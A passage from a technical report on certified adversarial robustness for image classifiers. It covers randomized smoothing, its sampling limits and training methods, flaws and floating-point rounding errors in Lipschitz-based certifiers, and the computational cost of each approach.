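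The comparison is also not fully controlled, because memory limits meant using fewer LOT, Cayley and Cholesky layers. It therefore compares what each layer type achieves on given hardware, not at equal depth. LOT came within 1.5 points of the best clean accuracy with two layers instead of twelve. The experiment can't show whether this is because a LOT layer contributes more to accuracy than the others or because depth adds little in this setting. SLL had all twelve layers but no higher clean accuracy than LOT, so the advantage of residual layers that Brau and colleagues cite doesn't appear here. LiResNet's architecture may already provide what a residual layer would add.

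## How does Gaussian smoothing certify any classifier by sampling?

Randomized smoothing turns a base classifier f, which can be any function from images to labels, into a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + z) = c).

Here z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The certificate applies to g, not to f, which may be as fragile as any ordinary network.

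Let pA be the probability of the most likely label and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label everywhere within an L2 distance of

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 2. Lecuyer and colleagues had proved the first guarantee of this kind using tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues had improved it, but both guarantees gave smaller radii for the same probabilities.

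In practice, people usually replace pB with 1 − pA, the most it could be. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the radius becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA),

which is positive only if pA is above one half. This simplification costs little when one label dominates. With pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.03, it gives 1.64σ instead of 1.76σ. It costs more when the votes are spread over many classes. With pA = 0.4 and pB = 0.2, the full formula certifies 0.29σ and the simplified one certifies nothing.

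### Why a half-space is the worst case

The proof has to cover every base classifier f that gives the top label with probability pA, since nothing else about f is known. With two classes, let A be the set of images to which f gives the top label. A noisy copy of x lands in A with probability pA. The certificate depends on how small this probability can become when an attacker moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ.

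At any point u, the noise density around x + δ divided by the density around x is

exp( (δ·(u − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ² ).

This ratio depends only on how far u lies in the direction of δ. The worst set A contains the points farthest in the opposite direction, because their probability around x is largest relative to their probability around x + δ. If A left out some of these points and included others farther along δ, swapping the two groups could keep pA the same and lower A's probability around x + δ. The worst A is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The same argument underlies the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, which describes the best test for telling two distributions apart.

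Along any single direction, the noise is an ordinary Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to have probability pA around x, its boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving to x + δ brings the centre closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the probability falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This probability is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below the simplified radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA). With more classes, the worst case for the runner-up is a half-space on the side δ points toward, whose probability rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two probabilities are equal when ‖δ‖ equals R in the full formula.

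R is also the largest radius that can be certified from pA and pB alone. For any longer perturbation, the half-space construction gives a base classifier that has the same probabilities but whose smoothed label changes. If f is linear, g is identical to f and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary. A neural network's decision regions are rarely half-spaces, so its smoothed version may be stable well beyond R.

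The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, although a given radius means a smaller change per pixel in a larger image. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognizable at a higher σ, because averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. The higher σ allows a larger radius, since the radius grows in proportion to σ.

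### From votes to a certificate

For a neural network, nobody can compute pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their certification procedure has four steps, with these standard settings:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the label's true probability, using a failure probability α of 0.001.
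4. If p is above one half, return the label with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k of n copies get the label, p is the label probability at which a count of k or more would have probability exactly α. If the true probability were lower than p, such a high count would be even less likely. The bound therefore exceeds the true probability in at most α = 0.1% of runs, and only those runs can produce a false certificate.

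The procedure uses one sample to choose a label and a separate one to bound that label's probability. The label with the highest count often leads partly by chance, so a bound computed from the same copies would be too high too often. If the first sample picks the wrong label, the second will usually put p below one half, and the procedure abstains.

For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier assigns the chosen label to 95,000 of the 100,000 copies. The lower bound is 0.948, Φ⁻¹(0.948) is about 1.62, and the certified radius is about 0.81. The raw share of 0.95 would have given a radius of 0.82. With 950 of 1,000 copies, the share is the same but the bound drops to 0.925 and the radius to 0.72. With 50,300 of 100,000 copies, the bound is 0.498, which is below 0.5, so the procedure abstains even though most copies got the label.

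A user who needs only a label can use far fewer copies. The prediction procedure compares the counts of the two most common labels and abstains if a fair coin could plausibly have produced the lead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise these rates with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which can bring the top label's probability down to just above one half, where a finite sample often can't separate the two labels. The certificate still holds because g's true label hasn't changed, but the procedure abstains.

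### How the sample size limits the radius

Even if f gives the same label to every noisy copy, the certified radius is finite. When all n votes agree, the Clopper–Pearson bound solves pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n), and the largest possible radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001, this gives:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on pA | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
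| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Ten times as many samples add only 0.6σ to 0.75σ to the certified radius, because the Gaussian tail thins out quickly. By the same formula, a radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

This limit explains the sudden drops in published results. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used 10,000 copies per ImageNet image, which makes the limit 1.60 at σ = 0.5. Its certified accuracy at that noise level falls from 38.1% at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2.0. The limit also shows an error in a summary table by Cohen and colleagues, which lists a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5, even though 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius above 1.90 at that noise level. Carlini and colleagues quote the same 19% alongside a clean accuracy of 44%, which belongs to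 the model with σ = 1.0.

Raising σ reaches large radii with much less computation, but more noise hides more of the image. In the same ImageNet experiments, clean accuracy fell from 82.8% at σ = 0.25 to 60.0% at σ = 1.0.

### Smoothing as a Lipschitz constraint

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) derive the same radius from a Lipschitz bound. Let p(x) be the probability that f returns a given class for a noisy copy of x. They prove that, for any f, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

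Their proof bounds the slope of p(x) at a point where it equals p. In any given direction, the slope is again largest for a half-space perpendicular to that direction, where it equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, with φ the standard Gaussian density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule the slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is at most the product of the two, 1/σ.

Each class c gets the score σΦ⁻¹(p_c(x)), where p_c(x) is the probability of that class. Each score is one-Lipschitz, and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest score. A perturbation δ can lower the top score by at most ‖δ‖ and raise a rival's by at most ‖δ‖, so the label can't change while ‖δ‖ is less than half the margin between the top two scores, which is the radius of Cohen and colleagues.

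The divisor is 2, not √2 as in a one-Lipschitz network, because smoothing limits each score separately, and two scores can both change by the full amount allowed at the same time. With two classes, the scores are always negatives of each other, since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), so when one falls the other rises by the same amount.

Like one-Lipschitz networks, smoothing derives a certified radius from the margin of a function with a known Lipschitz bound. The bound comes from averaging over noise instead of from the design of the layers, so the base classifier can use attention, normalization or any other layer. However, the smoothed scores have to be estimated by sampling.

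The untransformed probability p(x) is also Lipschitz, with a constant of 0.40/σ, but a certificate based on this constant could never exceed 1.25σ, even for a unanimous vote. Salman and colleagues put the limit at about 0.63σ because the constant in their proof is twice as large as necessary. Transforming p(x) by Φ⁻¹ allows larger certificates because it accounts for the fact that, near 0 and 1, the probability has to change much more slowly than the constant 0.40/σ allows.

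The Lipschitz bound also limits how far an attack can shift the vote when it fails to change the label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives lower and upper limits on the probability after a perturbation of length r, which in this report's notation are Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) ± r/σ). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, a perturbation of length 0.25 leaves the probability between 0.87 and 0.98.

### Training the base classifier on noise

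The theorem holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary one gets small radii or none. On a 32 × 32 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, far more than any radius that smoothing with this noise can certify. An ordinary network never sees images this noisy in training and tends to mislabel them. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also notes that smoothing needs a noise-aware base model in practice.

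Cohen and colleagues use the simplest remedy, noise augmentation. They add fresh Gaussian noise to each training image, with the same σ used for certification, and train the network to predict the original label.

SmoothAdv, by Salman and colleagues, adds adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images that an attack has found. The attack targets the smoothed classifier. Let F(x) be the base network's probability for the true class y. For each training image, SmoothAdv looks within a fixed radius for the point x′ that maximizes

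−log( average of F(x′ + z) over the noise z ).

The training method estimates the network's average output from one to eight noisy copies of an image, takes a few gradient steps to find an adversarial image, and then trains the network on noisy copies of that adversarial image. It uses the same noise samples for every step of the attack and for training, which makes the attack more stable.

The logarithm has to be taken after averaging the probabilities. Suppose two noisy copies give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001. The loss computed from the average probability is 0.8, while the average of the two separate losses is 4.7, nearly all of it from one copy, even though that copy counts as only one vote. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks based on the average of the losses and found them ineffective. Salman and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training of the base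 classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv. On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58% with the same certification procedure.

The attack makes training slow. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, replace it with a penalty on disagreement between noisy copies. For each image, they average the network's predictions over several copies. The loss then has two terms:

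average over copies of [ CE(prediction, true label) + λ · CE(prediction, average prediction) ].

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities match a target, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term trains the network to predict the correct label, and the second trains it to give every noisy copy the same prediction. If it did, the vote would be unanimous and the radius as large as the sample size allows. Two noisy copies per image are enough for training. One of Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 models was more robust than those from the other methods they tested, and trained 2.7 times faster.

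MACER, an earlier method by Zhai and colleagues, instead maximizes an approximation of the certified radius. Jeong and Shin report that MACER produces networks with very large score gaps, whereas consistency training produces lower but steadier confidence. Voting uses only the top label for each noisy copy, so a large radius doesn't require high confidence on each one.

### Removing the noise before classifying

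Denoised smoothing can use a classifier that was not trained on noisy images. A separate network, the denoiser, first estimates the clean image, and the classifier then labels the estimate. The certificate needs no new proof because the two networks together form a base classifier.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020), which introduced the method, trained its denoisers for this purpose. Certified accuracy was nearly as high as that of Cohen and colleagues when the classifier's internals were accessible, but lower when the classifier could only be queried, as with an online service.

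Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model. Such a model generates images by removing noise step by step, so its training consists of recovering clean images from noisy ones. At each timestep, the model expects an input of the form

√a · x + √(1 − a) · (standard Gaussian noise),

where a falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases. Smoothing produces x + z instead, with no shrinking of the image. Multiplying x + z by √a gives the right form if aσ² = 1 − a, or σ² = (1 − a)/a. Carlini and colleagues therefore choose the timestep whose a satisfies this equation, rescale the noisy image and pass it to the model. Their diffusion models take pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances. A noise level of 0.5 on the usual scale thus becomes 1.0 in the equation, and a is 0.5.

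The diffusion model runs only once on each noisy copy, which gives a blurry image that is mostly faithful to the original. The usual generation process takes many steps, and each step adds fresh noise that destroys information about the original image. The model then replaces the lost information with sharp but invented detail, sometimes from another class.

The added randomness seems to be the problem, not the number of steps. A sampler that adds no fresh noise beat the single pass at every noise level tested. At σ = 1.0, a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 correctly labelled 53.8% of images from the sampler, compared with 35.8% of those from a single pass. But the sampler runs the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy, and certification uses thousands of copies.

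Carlini and colleagues trained several models to find out why a diffusion model, which is just a denoiser when used for a single pass, should beat a custom denoiser. When they trained a model only on noise with σ = 0.5, a standard classifier labelled 60.1% of its outputs correctly at that noise level. Training on three noise levels raised this to 68.1%, and training on the full range of a normal diffusion model raised it to 72.3%. Training on other noise levels evidently helps, even though less of the training is then at σ = 0.5.

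### Training against the denoiser's errors

A denoised image still differs from the clean one. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the difference out. If e is the noise that was added, in units of σ, and ê is the diffusion model's estimate of it, then

denoised image = clean image + σ · (e − ê).

The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, a problem known as covariate shift. Across 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ.

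Carlini and colleagues had already reduced this problem by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. For a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%. But they drew the noise at random, so training rarely included the denoiser's worst mistakes.

Hedayatnia and colleagues look for those mistakes. They add random noise to a training image, denoise the result and compute the classifier's loss. They then change the noise in the direction that increases the loss, usually in a single step, and train the classifier on the denoised image that the changed noise produces. The diffusion model stays fixed because retraining it would take far more computation.

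Certification still uses ordinary Gaussian noise and the same voting procedure, so the guarantee is unchanged. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.75 was 54.6%, compared with 48.8% after fine-tuning on random noise. Each figure comes from 500 test images and has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

### Choosing the noise level for each image

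All these methods use one σ for every image, although some images stay recognizable under much more noise than others. Choosing σ separately for each image x could give larger radii, but it invalidates the proof. An attacker who moves x to x + δ might also change the chosen σ, and the vote at x + δ would then come from a different smoothed classifier.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this by also certifying the choice of σ. Suppose σ stays the same within a distance R₁ of x, and the vote at that σ has a certified radius of R₂. Within the smaller of the two distances, the system behaves exactly like a smoothed classifier with a fixed σ, so the usual certificate holds there. Sun and colleagues also checked their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

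To obtain R₁, they treat choosing σ as a classification problem with three classes, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. A second network, the variance estimator, picks one of them, and randomized smoothing with a fixed σ of 1.0 certifies its choice. The classifier then votes on the image at the chosen σ.

Either certificate can fail, so each gets half of the failure probability, 0.0005 instead of 0.001. This hardly affects the radius, which falls from 0.8277 to 0.8267 with σ = 1.0, 100,000 copies and a vote share of 0.8. The extra vote adds about 60% to the running time.

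To train the variance estimator, Sun and colleagues first estimate the certified radius of each training image at all three noise levels, using only 100 noisy copies. The training target gives more weight to a σ with a larger radius, so the penalty for a wrong choice is small when its radius is close to the best one. They add a consistency penalty like that of Jeong and Shin, because an unstable choice of σ makes R₁ small. Finally, they fine-tune the classifier on images denoised at the chosen noise levels. The estimator can also send images to different classifiers, each trained for one noise level.

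The method gives one model that works over a wider range of radii, but it doesn't match the best fixed σ at every radius. On CIFAR-10, it certifies 45.3% of images at radius 0.5, while denoised smoothing with σ fixed at 0.5 certifies 49.5% even without fine-tuning. At radius 2.0, which is beyond the sampling limit for σ = 0.5, the method certifies 6.7%.

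## How firm is each guarantee, and what does it cost to compute?

A smoothing certificate can be false if the noise samples are unrepresentative. With the usual failure probability of α = 0.001, someone who certified the same image 1,000 times with fresh noise would get at most one false certificate on average. This limit holds for any image, even one that an attacker chose, provided the attacker can't predict the noise. The real rate is usually lower, because an overestimated vote share makes a certificate false only if the label actually changes within the stated radius, and the radius already allows for the worst possible base classifier.

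### One certificate and many

The limit α applies to each run separately. Over 10,000 test images, it permits ten false certificates on average, which can inflate certified accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A system that depends on every certificate being true needs a smaller α, because the chance of at least one false certificate across 1,000 images can be as high as 63%. To keep that chance below 0.001 for a batch of 10,000 images, each certificate needs an α of one in ten million. With 100,000 unanimous votes, this reduces the largest possible radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

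α limits the share of runs that go wrong, not the share of issued certificates that are false. At a radius where only 1% of images get a certificate, up to a tenth of those certificates could be false. And if a system reruns the procedure whenever an image fails, ten attempts raise the limit for that image from 0.1% to about 1%.

A Lipschitz certificate involves no sampling, so it has no failure probability α. In a table of defences, Brau and colleagues mark certification with a tick for Lipschitz-bounded networks and a tick in brackets for smoothing.

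### Prediction and abstention in use

Because a smoothing certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, even getting a label without a certificate takes a hundred or more forward passes. When the procedure abstains, the system needs a fallback, such as asking a person or taking another picture.

Certified accuracy counts an abstention as an error, but in practice the two can have different consequences. An attacker can cause abstentions without changing the winning label, so the smoothing certificate protects against wrong answers but not abstentions. A one-Lipschitz network always returns a label and a radius, and its user has to decide which radii are too small to act on.

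With either method, a deployed system can certify only the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. The certificate is still useful because if its radius is 0.5 and the attacker moved the original image by less than that, the original lies inside the certified ball and the classifier gives it the same label.

### Errors in the Lipschitz constant

People call Lipschitz certificates deterministic because the same image always gets the same radius, but that radius can still be wrong. The theorem requires a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and exact arithmetic, while the program rounds its numbers and often stops iterative calculations before they converge.

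The power method, which LiResNet and CPL use, estimates a layer's spectral norm as ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ for a vector v that it improves step by step. No vector can give a ratio above the spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. An estimate that is too low makes the certified radius too large.

For example, take a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, and a starting vector with components 0.1 and 1 along the corresponding singular vectors. The estimate of the largest singular value is 0.942 after ten steps and 0.998 after twenty. If each of twelve layers had an estimate of 0.942 instead of theaccurate value of 1, the product would be about half the true product, and the certified radius would be about twice what the true bound allows.

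Gram iteration (Delattre et al., 2023) approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M by MᵀM, which squares every singular value, so the largest soon dominates. It then takes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. After n steps, the 2ⁿ-th root of this number is an upper bound on the original spectral norm. For the matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, the bound is 1.345 before the first step, then 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001 after each of the next four. Stopping early gives a smaller radius that is still valid.

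Layers that are orthogonal by formula can have similar problems. For example, SOC's truncated series can stretch a vector slightly. With six convolutions per layer and a skew-symmetric matrix of norm 1, the stretch is at most 0.015% per layer, or 0.3% over twenty layers. With a norm of 2, the stretch can reach 2.4% per layer and 62% over twenty, so a strict certificate has to include a bound on the truncation error.

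LOT's Newton iteration, in its usual form, changes singular values by the same rule as BCOP's, s(3 − s²)/2. If values below 1 have not reached 1 when the iteration stops, the layer shrinks some vectors too much, which lowers the margin but leaves the certificate valid. Values above 2.24 diverge. For example, 2.3 grows to 2.63 and then 5.18 in absolute value. The matrix must therefore be small enough before the iteration starts. For any of these layers, a sound upper bound on the spectral norm of the finished weights would catch any norm above 1.

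### Flaws in a published certifier

Ordinary programming errors can also produce false certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe three exploitable flaws in the reference code for the globally robust networks of Leino and colleagues, known as GloRo:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the power method added a billionth to each vector's length before rescaling it. For layers with very small weights, this made the estimated norm far too low.
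- When several classes tied for the highest score, the code left all of them out of the comparison instead of only the predicted class. If every score was equal, no rivals remained, and the code certified the image at every radius. The correct radius is zero.
- For extremely small weights, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0, so the code again certified everything.

To exploit the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network without robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer, which leaves the product of the two norms unchanged. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images. Someone could use the same trick to publish a fragile model with a high robustness score.

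An attacker who knows the weights but can't change them can still exploit the second flaw by searching for an input that makes all the scores zero. This attack worked on models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

As a remedy, Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose checker proves that code meets its specification. The certifier stores numbers as exact fractions and bounds the norms by Gram iteration. Between steps it shortens the fractions, measures the error this causes and adds it to the bound. The proofs assume a few standard facts of linear algebra.

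On three normally trained models, this certifier's certified accuracy was only 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points below GloRo's. The flaws therefore probably have little effect on published scores for honestly trained models, but they matter to anyone who relies on a model or an input from an untrusted source.

Computing the bounds with exact fractions took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, although certifying each image afterwards took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks without biases. Its CIFAR-10 model had a certified accuracy of 36.0% at radius 36/255, while the best unverified models of the time reached 78.1%.

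### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof still assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether this assumption can lead to false certificates. A network run in floating point is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. But the bound on a network's Lipschitz constant usually overstates its sensitivity, and this slack might have been enough to offset the rounding error.

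With standard 32-bit numbers, Murray found false certificates for all three of the earlier models, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With 16-bit numbers, the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii that papers normally report, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificate for any 32-bit model.

An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors produce false certificates at normal radii. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and had the output layer subtract the effect. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the large numbers cause large rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the Dafny certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. At least 24 of these certificates were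 false. The same change to the CIFAR-10 network produced at least 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

Murray's remedy is to subtract an allowance for rounding from the margin. The new test certifies an image at radius ε if, for every rival class,

computed score gap > K · ε + E₀ + E₁.

K is the largest rate at which the exact gap can change, and it is at most √2 times the network's Lipschitz constant. E₀ bounds the rounding error in the gap at the image itself, and E₁ bounds it at every other image within ε. The proof adds three bounds: E₀ for the difference between the computed and exact gaps at the image, K · ε for the change in the exact gap between the image and the perturbed image, and E₁ for the difference between the exact and computed gaps at the perturbed image.

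The allowance lowers certified accuracy by different amounts. Running the network once on each image in 64-bit numbers before deployment shows how large the rounding errors and internal signals really are, and recovers part of the loss:

| Model | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed (%) | Rounding covered (%) | Rounding covered, with measurements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
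| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 0.3 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the rounding allowance is much larger relative to K · ε than it is on EMNIST. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, and a CIFAR-10 image is nearly three times as long as an EMNIST image, while the certified radius is less than half as large. The size of the network doesn't explain the loss, since the EMNIST network has the same architecture.

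The loss disappears if the deployed network itself runs in 64-bit numbers. In 16-bit numbers, Murray's method certifies nothing, which is a concern for models such as LipNeXt if they run in the 16-bit format used to train them. The proofs also don't yet cover residual connections, and they assume an activation that acts on each number separately, which excludes MaxMin. They therefore don't apply to the strongest networks of the kind described earlier.

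Murray also replaced most of the exact fractions in Gram iteration with 64-bit numbers and tracked the rounding error. This cut the norm computation for the CIFAR-10 network from many hours to 19.5 seconds. Certifying an image then took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory but not the program that implements it.

### Rounding in smoothing

Rounding inside the network doesn't invalidate a smoothing certificate, because the theorem allows any base classifier, including one that makes rounding errors. But the theorem also assumes exact Gaussian noise around the image, and a computer can only add rounded noise to a rounded image. The set of possible sums depends on the image, so the last digits of a noisy copy can contain information about the original. A base classifier that responds to those digits can behave in ways that the proof rules out.

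Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed an example in which smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example existed at a distance of 0.8. They also produced false certificates on CIFAR-10. For images with a fixed set of brightness levels, they gave a corrected procedure that is about as fast and assumes only a source of fair coin flips. It hardly changed the certificates for the image classifiers they tested. As with Lipschitz networks, deliberate constructions break the usual implementation, but ordinary models seem to be affected very little.

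### The cost per image

A one-Lipschitz network computes both the label and the certified radius in one forward pass, while smoothing typically needs 10,000 to 100,000 passes for a certificate. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, standard smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies of each image takes 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image on an A100, a data-centre GPU. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, smoothing takes 691 seconds per CIFAR-10 image even with a compact network.

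Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at 123.5 seconds each would take one GPU 71 days, while 500 images take 17 hours. Papers on smoothing therefore often certify only a subset. With 500 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the full set. Papers on Lipschitz networks can easily use every image.

Small radii need far fewer copies. At α = 0.001, 19 unanimous votes are enough to certify a radius of 0.5σ. The ratio of 100,000 to 1 applies only when aiming for a radius close to the largest that smoothing can certify.

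### Segmentation: a direct comparison of speed

The difference in computational cost is clearest in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or person. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a one-Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a standard convolutional network for this task. They made its layers orthogonal and rescaled the points where branches join so that the combined signal can't grow.

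The scores of all the pixels together form one long vector, and a perturbation of length ε can move this vector by at most ε. The attacker therefore has a single budget for the whole image. If pixel i has a certified radius of rᵢ, flipping a set of pixels requires

Σ rᵢ² ≤ ε²,

where the sum covers the pixels in the set. The certifier sorts the correctly labelled pixels by radius and counts how many of the cheapest ones fit into the budget. For example, if every pixel had a radius of 0.01, an attacker with ε = 0.1 could flip at most 100 pixels, out of about a million in a 1024 × 1024 image.

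For comparison, Massena and colleagues ran SegCertify, a smoothing method by Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), on an ordinary DeepLabV3 that they had trained with noise. SegCertify votes on every pixel, limits the chance of even one false certificate in the whole image to α, and abstains on uncertain pixels. The comparison counts abstentions as errors. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the results with α = 0.001 were:

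| Radius | Method | Passes | Certified pixel accuracy (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One-Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5 | 59.8 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1 | 62.1 |
| 0.17 | One-Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9 | 60.3 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8 | 63.3 |

The one-Lipschitz figures cover the full test set, while the smoothing figures cover only 100 images. The Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster, but smoothing certifies more pixels when it uses 80 or 120 passes.

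Going from 60 to 120 passes added only 3 seconds, so most of the speed difference doesn't come from the passes. SegCertify seems to spend nearly all its time on statistical tests for a million pixels. The result of each test depends only on the number of votes, so a short lookup table could replace most of this work. At about 0.05 seconds per pass, smoothing would then be perhaps 30 to 60 times slower instead of 600.

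The sharp jumps in accuracy also have a likely statistical cause. If SegCertify must first divide α by the number of pixels, it needs 95 unanimous votes to certify a single pixel at radius 0.17 with σ = 0.2. Sixty passes are too few, so the best setting used σ = 0.4, whose stronger noise obscures more of the image. With 120 passes, σ = 0.2 became possible.

SegCertify identifies the pixels whose labels can't change, while the Lipschitz certificate limits only how many labels can change. High pixel accuracy can also hide weak guarantees for small objects. For people in the street scenes, Massena and colleagues divided the overlap between the predicted and true areas by the total area they cover. This ratio was 47.4% on clean images, but the certificate at radius 0.1 guarantees only 3.8%. On medical images of polyps, the certificate at the same radius guarantees only that the network misses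 no more than 61% of the polyp pixels.

In the Cityscapes comparison, smoothing may do better because its certificate is tighter or because its base network is more accurate. To separate these explanations, Massena and colleagues applied both methods to the same one-Lipschitz network, using 128 × 128 pictures of cats and dogs, a radius of 0.1 and α = 0.01. For each number of noisy copies, they chose the best of seven noise levels. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 copies per image to beat the Lipschitz certificate, which made it about 2,000 times slower.

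Because both methods certify the same network, the experiment compares only the certification methods. The Lipschitz certificate uses one constant for all images, so it doesn't account for any extra stability around a particular image. Smoothing can detect some of that stability, but with few noisy copies, the allowance for sampling error weakens the certificate more than the extra stability strengthens it. On Cityscapes, where smoothing had its own network, it needed only 80 to 120 passes to outperform the Lipschitz method. Much of its advantage there probably comes from being able to use an unconstrained network, though the two experiments also differ in images and settings. The shared-network test can't show which method is better when each uses the network that suits it best.

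### Faster smoothing

Some methods make smoothing faster without weakening the guarantee. A confidence sequence gives a lower bound on the vote probability that holds simultaneously at every sample size, so the procedure can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that Voráček's 2024 version cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 changed by at most half a percentage point.

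Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS) goes further by replacing the noisy passes with a calculation. It runs the network once and approximates everything before the last layer with a linear function around the image. Gaussian noise passed through a linear function is still Gaussian, so LBS can calculate an approximate distribution of the class scores. It converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities, and draws 100,000 samples from it, which takes very little time. LBS then uses the share of samples in which the predicted class has the highest probability in the usual Clopper–Pearson bound and radius formula. It takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and on the Raspberry Pi it cuts the time from 691 seconds to 1.4.

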